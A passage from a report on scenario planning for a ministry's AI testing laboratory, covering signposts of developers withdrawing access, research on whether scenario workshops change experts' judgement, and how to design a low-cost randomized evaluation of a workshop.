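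A useful signpost is visible to the ministry, much more likely in one scenario than in the others, and early enough for the ministry to respond. Fathom's *The Future of Work* describes four futures for employment and predicts that 2027 and 2028 will begin to show which one is arriving, but warns that some necessary responses could be years behind schedule by then. A sign that developers will cut off access in 12 months comes too late for a ministry that needs three years to train its testers, but it may leave enough time to buy computers and download the best open-weight models.

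| Signpost | What it points to | Response | Who watches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A leading developer releases a model without early access for any foreign government | Developers stop granting access | Send parliament the access bill ahead of schedule | The lawyer who drafted it |
| No leading developer lets an independent evaluator publish for a year | Developers stop granting access | Ask the governments where developers are based to negotiate | A diplomat |
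| On the ministry's own tests, the best open-weight model is over a year behind the best closed one | Open-weight models trail by years | Move money from computers to lawyers and negotiators | The head of testing |

Each row names a response because a signpost without one leads to worry but no action. The people watching each signpost are the ones who would have to carry out or at least begin the response, so they have a reason to check it. They could meet for half an hour every quarter, and the minutes should record the reading even when nothing has changed.

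Single events can mislead. Suppose the ministry has three signposts for the same scenario, and each has a 10% chance of appearing in a given year even if the world isn't heading there. The chance that at least one appears is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%,

but the chance that two or more appear is about 3%. If the scenario really is on its way and each signpost has a 60% chance of appearing, at least one will show up with a probability of about 94%, but two or more with only 65%. So a single signpost should lead to something cheap, such as a meeting or a phone call, and the ministry can save the expensive responses for two. These sums treat the signposts as independent. In practice, one quarrel between governments could set off all three at once, so the ministry should choose signposts with different causes.

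Software can do some of the monitoring. The German appliedAI Institute uses AI to collect news for *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), its outlook for the next 36 months, and human experts review what the AI finds. The page shows the dates of the last update and the last expert review, and warns that relevant developments may be missing. Showing the date of the last expert review is worth copying, because readers can then tell whether people are still checking the news.

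### Which exercises changed a decision

No public record seems to show that any of the exercises in this section has changed a law, a budget or a government's plan.

| Exercise | What is on record |
| --- | --- |
| RAND and the Long Run Institute, June 2024 | A trial of the method, with suggestions for future workshops |
| Privy Council Office and CIGI, March 2025 | Use as an argument in Canadian policy debate |
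| Partnership on AI and the Windfall Trust, July 2026 | Proposals, with two reports to follow |
| The IMF's two scenarios, 2026 | Advice to governments |
| *AI 2027* and its grading | Repeated changes to its authors' own forecasts |

The Canadian entry is based on the Network for Strategic Analysis article *What security benefits or risks should the government of Canada consider*, which cites the Ottawa exercise as a reason to prepare for very capable AI within five years. The article shows that the exercise's conclusions reached people who write about policy, but it doesn't connect them to any spending. The US Department of Labor did draw on Partnership on AI's guidelines for its 2024 principles on AI and workers, but those guidelines came out three years before the workshop.

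Some of these exercises are recent, and budget documents rarely mention the meetings that shaped them, so a missing record is only weak evidence that nothing happened. A record of change wouldn't prove that an exercise was good, either. Shell's scenario work has one of the clearest links to a decision in this history, but that decision was to buy half of a reactor business that never made a profit.

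The ministry can keep its own record of how the scenarios changed its plans at almost no cost. Before the workshop, the organiser saves a dated copy of the laboratory plan and its budget. Four weeks after the workshop, the senior official receives the revised plan, with a note on each altered line naming the scenario that prompted the change and the person who agreed to it. If parliament later asks why the ministry bought its own computers, officials can use the note to trace the decision to the scenario in which the developers stopped answering the telephone.

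## Testing whether an exercise changed anyone's thinking

The ministry's note would show which scenario officials cited when they bought the computers, but not whether they would have bought them anyway, or whether the workshop changed the opinions of the nurses, lawyers and engineers who attended. To find that out, the organiser has to measure something before the workshop starts, and it isn't obvious what to measure.

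### Why "the scenario came true" is a poor test

Whether a scenario came true is a poor test of the exercise, though many people use it. The ministry's two-by-two matrix shows why. By 2030 the leading developers will either grant access or refuse it, and open-weight models will trail the best ones by months or by years, so one of the four cells has to come roughly true, however badly the team did its work.

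A longer list of scenarios is also more likely to include what happens, but most people who praise old scenarios mention only the one that came true. When Abdelwahed and colleagues compared Polyscene's stories with later wars, they reported both how many pairs of countries the program had put at war and how many fought, so readers can at least take the number of guesses into account.

The test also fails scenarios that help prevent the events they describe. If the hospital story persuades parliament to pass an access law in 2027, and the testers then find the dangerous model before criminals do, nobody attacks the hospitals and the story turns out wrong.

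Judging the decision by its results is hardly better. Suppose the ministry builds the laboratory and nothing bad happens by 2035. The laboratory may have prevented an attack, or the money may have bought nothing. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) rejects this test because too many other things influence how a decision turns out. It also mentions a 2001 study in which companies that used scenario planning grew faster and made more profit. Scenario planning may have helped them, or successful companies may have had more money to spend on it.

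### What to measure instead

Effects close to the workshop are easier to look for. *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis* (Frith and Tapinos, 2020) sorts the benefits that other writers promise into two kinds. Some "open up" thinking, for example by starting a wider debate or unsettling conventional views. Others "close down" on a decision by producing options and comparing them. The paper concentrates on one early effect, a change in how participants think about the problem, because it has to happen before most of the later benefits can.

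Goodspeed (2017), in *An Evaluation Framework for the Use of Scenarios in Urban Planning*, separates psychological, institutional and system outcomes. For the ministry, a psychological outcome would be an official who starts to doubt that voluntary access will last. An institutional outcome would be a bill being drafted, and a system outcome would be safer hospitals. The later outcomes on this list matter more to us, but they are harder to attribute to a one-day exercise.

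Four measures seem practical, and each can mislead.

| What might change | How the ministry could measure it | How the measure can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs | Each person's estimate of the chance that a leading developer refuses early access by the end of 2027 | A changed belief isn't necessarily a better one |
| The range of outcomes people allow for | The shortest and longest delay they can imagine between the best models and open-weight ones | A range from zero to ten years is safe but useless |
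| Quality of decisions | How many planted faults they find in an invented plan | People may not use the skill on their own plans |
| Later action | Altered lines in the plan or the budget | Officials might have altered them anyway |

Anecdotes about what organisations did after an exercise are the easiest evidence to find. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* says a scenario called "Brave New World", about a deregulated global market, convinced managers at the delivery company UPS to invest in retail locations. The article also says there is almost no empirical evidence of how scenario planning affects executives' judgement. We don't know what UPS would have done without the scenario, and companies seldom publicise exercises that led to no action.

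### Experiments with students

Researchers have mostly tested whether scenarios reduce overconfidence. People are overconfident if, for example, they are 90% sure that each range they give contains the right answer, but only half of the ranges do.

In *Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993), MBA students chose a strategic issue, forecast quantities that mattered to it, such as a profit margin or market share, and gave a confidence range for each forecast. Their ranges widened after they worked with scenarios, which is the desired result if the aim is to reduce overconfidence. But the study had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges just because they were asked to think again.

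Three years later, Kuhn and Sniezek got the opposite result with psychology undergraduates. As Phadnis and colleagues summarise the study, the students forecast quantities such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate five decades ahead, and those who had used one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group. The students in the two studies also differed in how much they knew about what they were forecasting. Business students know something about profit margins, but few undergraduates have any idea what Chicago's murder rate will be in fifty years, so a plausible scenario may make them feel they know more than they do.

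Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students for a different bias, framing, which leads people to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. An official might approve a laboratory that would "catch seven dangerous models in ten" but reject one that would "miss three in ten". Scenario planning reduced the bias, and it improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did.

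The finding on framing is the stronger of the two, because students can't easily fake being unaffected by one wording if they don't know about the other. The other finding relies on students' ratings of their own decisions, according to Phadnis and colleagues, and people who have just finished an absorbing exercise probably rate their decisions generously.

### Experts judging real investments

By 2014 Phadnis and colleagues had found only these three experiments on whether scenarios change judgement, all with students. They then ran three workshops with people who worked in freight transport, including chief executives of haulage firms, transport managers at large companies and government planners. Each workshop helped an American public agency decide on infrastructure for the next 30 years, and the head of the agency told the participants that their advice would count.

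Two to five days before a workshop, the experts said online whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, keeping a similar mix of professions in each, and sent out a brochure about it. On the morning of the workshop, groups of 10 to 15 discussed their scenario. Each person divided 100 points among the investments, vetoed one to three as wasteful, and showed the result with poker chips. The experts answered the original questions again at midday. After lunch, everyone watched videos of all the scenarios and compared the votes, and the experts answered the questions once more at the end.

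| Host | What the experts judged | Pairs of answers | Before | After all the scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A state transport department | 16 investments | 343 | 46% "highly certain" | 46% "highly certain" |
| An ocean port | 15 investments | 285 | Average confidence 81.1% | Average confidence 81.4% |
| A federal transport agency | How to fund 13 types of infrastructure | 351 | 65% chose the least flexible strategy | 50% chose it |

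At the first two workshops, the experts changed 55% of their judgements at the state department and almost 70% at the port, but their average confidence barely changed because the increases and decreases cancelled out. The share of investments they recommended at the state department also fell from 80% to 73%. It is therefore worth giving each participant a code number so that organisers can compare individual answers. The average confidence of Brundage's nine Oxford respondents also barely changed, but their individual answers may have changed a good deal.

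Some of that movement was probably noise. People who answer the same question twice in one week often give slightly different answers, even if nothing has happened in between. The port's questionnaire offered 14 possible answers per investment and the state department's offered eight, not counting "do not know". The experts changed more answers at the port, as we would expect if some of the changes were noise. A control group would have shown how many answers would have changed without the exercise, but the researchers couldn't have one because the agencies wanted everybody's advice.

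Noise doesn't explain the direction of the changes. After the morning session at the port, when experts changed their minds about an investment their group had voted useful in its own scenario, they became more favourable 63% of the time (39 of 62). For investments their group had voted wasteful, the figure was 31% (22 of 70).

Even so, the scenario may not have caused this pattern. The experts had spent the morning with the group whose vote defined "useful" and "wasteful", and had taken part in that vote. One persuasive colleague could have produced the same pattern without any scenario. The significance tests also treat every judgement as independent, although each expert supplied up to 15 of them.

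At both workshops, experts changed only about 36% of the judgements they had been most certain of, but more than 70% of the rest. This is partly because people at the top of a confidence scale can only move down. Still, it is bad news for the ministry, which hopes to change the mind of the official who is sure that developers will go on cooperating.

At the federal agency, 27 experts chose among four strategies for each type of infrastructure, ranging from paying for specific projects to setting money aside for later. The share who chose specific projects fell from 65% to 50%, and the share who chose the second most flexible strategy rose from 12% to 23%. This is the clearest effect of the three workshops, and it matches what people say scenarios are for. But participants could see from the questionnaire which strategies were more flexible. After a day of discussing uncertainty, they could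 have guessed which answer would please the organisers, and without a comparison group we can't tell how many did.

### Scenarios against forecasts

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) directly compares scenarios with forecasts, the comparison an organiser needs when choosing between them. Participants recommended a strategy for managing an imaginary fishery with several goals and a very uncertain future. They all used a software tool to explore a large set of options, but the tool presented the uncertainty as scenarios to one group and as forecasts to the other.

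Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but people who had seen scenarios picked robust strategies significantly more often. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

This is some of the best evidence for the scoring tables that officials use to find robust options, because it compares two versions of the same task. Lempert has spent much of his career at RAND developing methods for finding robust strategies, so it would help if researchers with no stake in the answer repeated the comparison.

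Whether the participants chose better is a separate question. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, a project description from the Center for Climate Systems Research, describes a plan to measure how often people found the successful adaptive strategy, or "right" decision. The researchers could do this because they had invented the fishery. In the labour ministry's case, retraining beat the trigger law on average if the fast future was less than 20% likely. An official who can't stop thinking about the fast future would choose the trigger law even if that chance were 5%, and would do slightly worse on average. Scenarios may improve the choices of people who ignore bad outcomes but mislead people who already dwell on them.

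### Probabilities that add up to more than 100%

Philip Tetlock's experiments, described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), give the strongest reason to measure beliefs carefully. He asked specialists to imagine in detail how different futures might come about for countries such as Canada and Japan. Some then gave the possible outcomes probabilities that summed to more than 100%, although only one outcome could happen.

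The effect was stronger among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and had the better forecasting record overall. Hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, found it easier to dismiss stories that didn't fit. Open-mindedness helps with most forecasting, but here it led the foxes to give some credence to every story.

Suppose a ministry official thinks there is a 50% chance that developers will still grant access in 2030. The facilitator then asks the official to imagine four ways of losing access and judge how likely each is to be the main cause.

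| Outcome in 2030 | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers still grant access | 50% | 50% |
| They have stopped, mainly because a race made them secretive | | 30% |
| They have stopped, mainly because of a trade dispute | | 20% |
| They have stopped, mainly because of a new American law | | 15% |
| They have stopped, mainly because of a merger | | 10% |
| All the ways of stopping together | 50% | 75% |
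| Total | 100% | 125% |

Each figure looks reasonable alone. The official may have learned something, since a merger is easy to overlook. But if the chance of losing access is 75%, the chance of keeping it must be 25%, and the official still puts it at 50%.

Scaling the estimates down to total 100% doesn't solve the problem. Dividing them by 1.25 gives a 40% chance of keeping access. Suppose the facilitator had asked for ways in which access could continue, and the official's estimates for those came to 70%, with losing access still at 50%. The total would be 120%, and scaling it down would give a 58% chance of keeping access. The official's estimate would therefore be 40% or 58%, depending on which outcome the facilitator chose to describe in detail. Organisers could use this to get the answer they want, or bias the result by accident.

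A related error may explain Schoemaker's wider ranges. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the cause is the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find detailed stories too likely. If a vivid story makes an extreme outcome seem more likely, people widen their ranges to include it, so they become less overconfident only because one error offsets another.

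Derbyshire and colleagues doubt this explanation. They failed to reproduce Schoemaker's result in a similar experiment, and they count the workshops by Phadnis and colleagues as another failure to reproduce it. The workshops are weaker evidence than Derbyshire and colleagues suggest. They assume that participants in both studies wrote narratives, but Phadnis and colleagues gave their experts finished scenarios to read. The experts also rated their certainty about a recommendation instead of giving numerical ranges.

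The ministry can check at no cost whether the workshop's stories inflated people's estimates. The survey should ask for the chance of each outcome separately, without forcing the total to 100%. If the totals rise from about 100% before the workshop to 125% after it, the stories have inflated the estimates, and the organiser shouldn't report them as what experts now believe. Participants can then correct their own totals.

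### What reviews since 2020 conclude

Frith and Tapinos found that most writers describe how to run a scenario exercise and assert that it works, but rarely show how a particular step leads to a particular result. They used published descriptions and their own experience as practitioners to explain how scenario planning works, but did not ask whether it does.

Frith and Tapinos illustrate their approach with a borrowed example. Cameras in a car park might reduce theft because thieves fear getting caught, or because drivers who see the cameras remember to lock their cars. If the second explanation is right, a sign would work as well. A scenario workshop might likewise change minds through the stories, through the arguments between colleagues, or just because people spent a day on a question they normally avoid. Without knowing which, an organiser who is short of time can't tell what to cut.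 Frith and Tapinos consider only the people who attend, so their conclusions may not apply to a minister who just reads the report.

Derbyshire and colleagues write that experiments are extremely rare and that researchers have tested few of the many approaches to creating scenarios. They argue that researchers could test the parts of a workshop separately, just as doctors test a drug and a social programme separately even if patients do best with both. This is their reply to the objection that an experiment is too simple to capture what happens in a real organisation. They recommend combining experiments, which show what changed, with case studies, which help explain how.

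They also warn against expecting the same result every time, because groups, organisations and issues differ. That is reasonable, but defenders of scenario planning could use it to excuse any disappointing result. Derbyshire and colleagues limit this by saying that a real effect should show up more often than not.

In January 2021 the Association of Professional Futurists set up a 24-person task force on evaluation, on the grounds that the field had been slow to study its own results systematically. The task force produced a survey and a toolkit.

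### What organisers of AI exercises have measured

Most AI exercises collect feedback forms, if they collect anything. A form that asks whether the day was useful measures satisfaction, which matters to an organiser who wants people to come back. But participants can enjoy an exercise that didn't change their thinking, or resent one that made them give up a favourite assumption.

| Exercise | What the organisers recorded | Type of evidence |
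| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and Griffin's scenario workshop, 2024 | Whether 23 people thought it a good use of their time | Satisfaction |
| Brundage's Oxford workshop, 2017 | Nine people's confidence in their predictions, before and after | Change in beliefs, with too few people to detect it |
| Intelligence Rising, 2020 to 2024 | Three facilitators' reflections on 43 games | Observers' impressions |
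| Jarvers's workshop on the EU's AI Act, 2025 | Eight people's attitudes before and after, then eight weeks of follow-up | Change in attitudes, and later action |

Among games, Intelligence Rising comes closest to having the right data. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they have carried out evaluations with players and will publish them separately. Their 2025 paper examines how running the games changed the facilitators' views, not the players'.

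When the players' results appear, they may show that players left more worried than they came. That would serve one of the game's two stated purposes, which is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. To show that the game also improved players' judgement, its designers would need a question with a right answer, or at least a case in which a well-informed player should become less worried.

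The workshop that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos describe is a useful model because they followed up on what people did, although it involved no scenarios. After 90 minutes, one developer wrote of seeing governance "less like a necessary evil". Seven of the eight participants still agreed afterwards that governance competes with product quality for time and resources. The researchers warn that the change in attitude may not last.

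They also tracked three actions that followed the workshop. The team installed software to log what its AI system does, checked whether users could tell they were dealing with AI, and began writing technical documentation. The developers had already planned to install the logging software to help them find faults, and the workshop showed them that it would also satisfy a legal requirement. The disclosure check found that the product already complied. Without a record of what the team intended beforehand, an outsider would have credited the workshop with more than it caused.

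### A test the ministry could afford

To test whether the ministry's seven-hour workshop for 16 people changed anyone's thinking, the organiser needs another 16 people, five questions and somebody outside the team to handle the answers.

The organiser invites 32 suitable people, explains that half will attend the workshop and half will comment in writing, and then draws lots within each profession to decide who does which. If the workshop can't do without a particular person, such as the only police cybercrime officer available, that person attends without entering the draw, and their answers are left out of the comparison. Drawing lots makes the two groups similar on average, but making them typical of the country would require choosing the 32 at random from the whole population.

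Everybody answers the same questions a week before the workshop, the day after it, and six months later:

- How likely is it that a leading developer will refuse a written request for early access by the end of 2027?
- How likely is each of these five outcomes for access in 2030? (The form doesn't force the total to 100%.)
- How many months will open-weight models trail the best models in 2030? Give a low and a high figure that you are 80% sure contain the answer.
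- Divide 100 points of the laboratory's budget among testers, lawyers, computers and a reserve.
- Here is another country's plan for a similar institution. What could go wrong with it?

The organiser invents the other country and its plan, and hides six faults in the plan. Each round needs its own version of equal difficulty, and people should get the versions in different orders, so that an easier one isn't mistaken for progress. A scorer who doesn't know which group or round each answer came from counts the faults people found. As with the imaginary fishery, the organiser knows the right answers.

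On the day of the workshop, the comparison group receives a written briefing with the same facts and the same four scenarios, and sends in comments. This tests whether a day of discussion adds anything to reading, but not whether scenarios are better than forecasts, because both groups get scenarios. To test that, an organiser could give the comparison group a briefing with forecasts instead of scenarios.

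Suppose the average estimate that a developer will refuse access rises from 40% to 55% in the workshop group and from 40% to 45% in the briefing group. The workshop's own contribution is

(55 − 40) − (45 − 40) = 10 percentage points.

Without the comparison group, the organiser would have credited the exercise with all 15 points. Five of those points could have come from the written scenarios, from answering the questions a second time, or from that week's news, all of which affected both groups.

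Ten points may still be luck. If individual changes vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 16 is

15 × √(1/16 + 1/16) ≈ 5.3 points,

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 21. With these numbers, the ministry has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true effect is about 15 points. The real position is somewhat worse, because people who talk all day influence one another. If the changes within each table of four have a correlation of 0.2, the 16 participants are worth about 10 independent ones. A single workshop also can't separate the method from the facilitator who happened to run it.

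| Part of the test | What it can show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same questions before and after | Who changed, in which direction, and whether totals rose above 100% | What caused the change |
| Comparison group with a briefing | Whether the day did more than the documents | Which part of the day did it, or whether scenarios beat forecasts |
| Plan with hidden faults | Whether people got better at finding weaknesses | Whether they will look for weaknesses in their own plans |
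| Follow-up after six months | Whether the change lasted, and what people did differently | Whether the decisions were good |

A follow-up at six months leaves enough time for enthusiasm to fade and a budget round to pass. It should ask both groups for one thing they did differently at work and a document that shows it. If a quarter of the 32 people don't reply, 24 are left, and those who found the workshop pointless are probably the least likely to answer. Some of the workshop group will also have talked to colleagues in the other group, which makes the two groups look more alike.

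After six months, the forecasting questions with near deadlines will also have answers, so the organiser can check whether changed beliefs were more accurate. The survey could include ten questions that will resolve in that time, each asking for a range that people are 80% sure contains the answer. If the workshop group's ranges contain the answer eight times in ten and the briefing group's only five, the workshop group's wider ranges were an improvement. If its ranges contain the answer every time, the workshop group may have become too cautious.

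The test takes participants much less time than the workshop. The comparison group spends about 45 minutes on the briefing and 20 minutes on each of three surveys, or 28 hours for 16 people. The workshop group spends another 16 hours on surveys. The total of 44 hours is about 40% of the 112 hours that the guests spend at the workshop, and the ministry also gets 16 sets of written comments on its plan. Preparing the invented plans and counting the faults might take staff a week.

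Before the first survey goes out, the organiser should write down what result would change the ministry's practice. For example, if the workshop group neither finds more hidden faults nor changes its beliefs more than the briefing group, the next exercise could be a mailing with a request for comments. One null result from 32 people is too weak to settle whether to make that change, so other organisers should use the same questions. Pooling four such tests with different facilitators would reduce the smallest reliably detectable effect from about 15 points to about seven.
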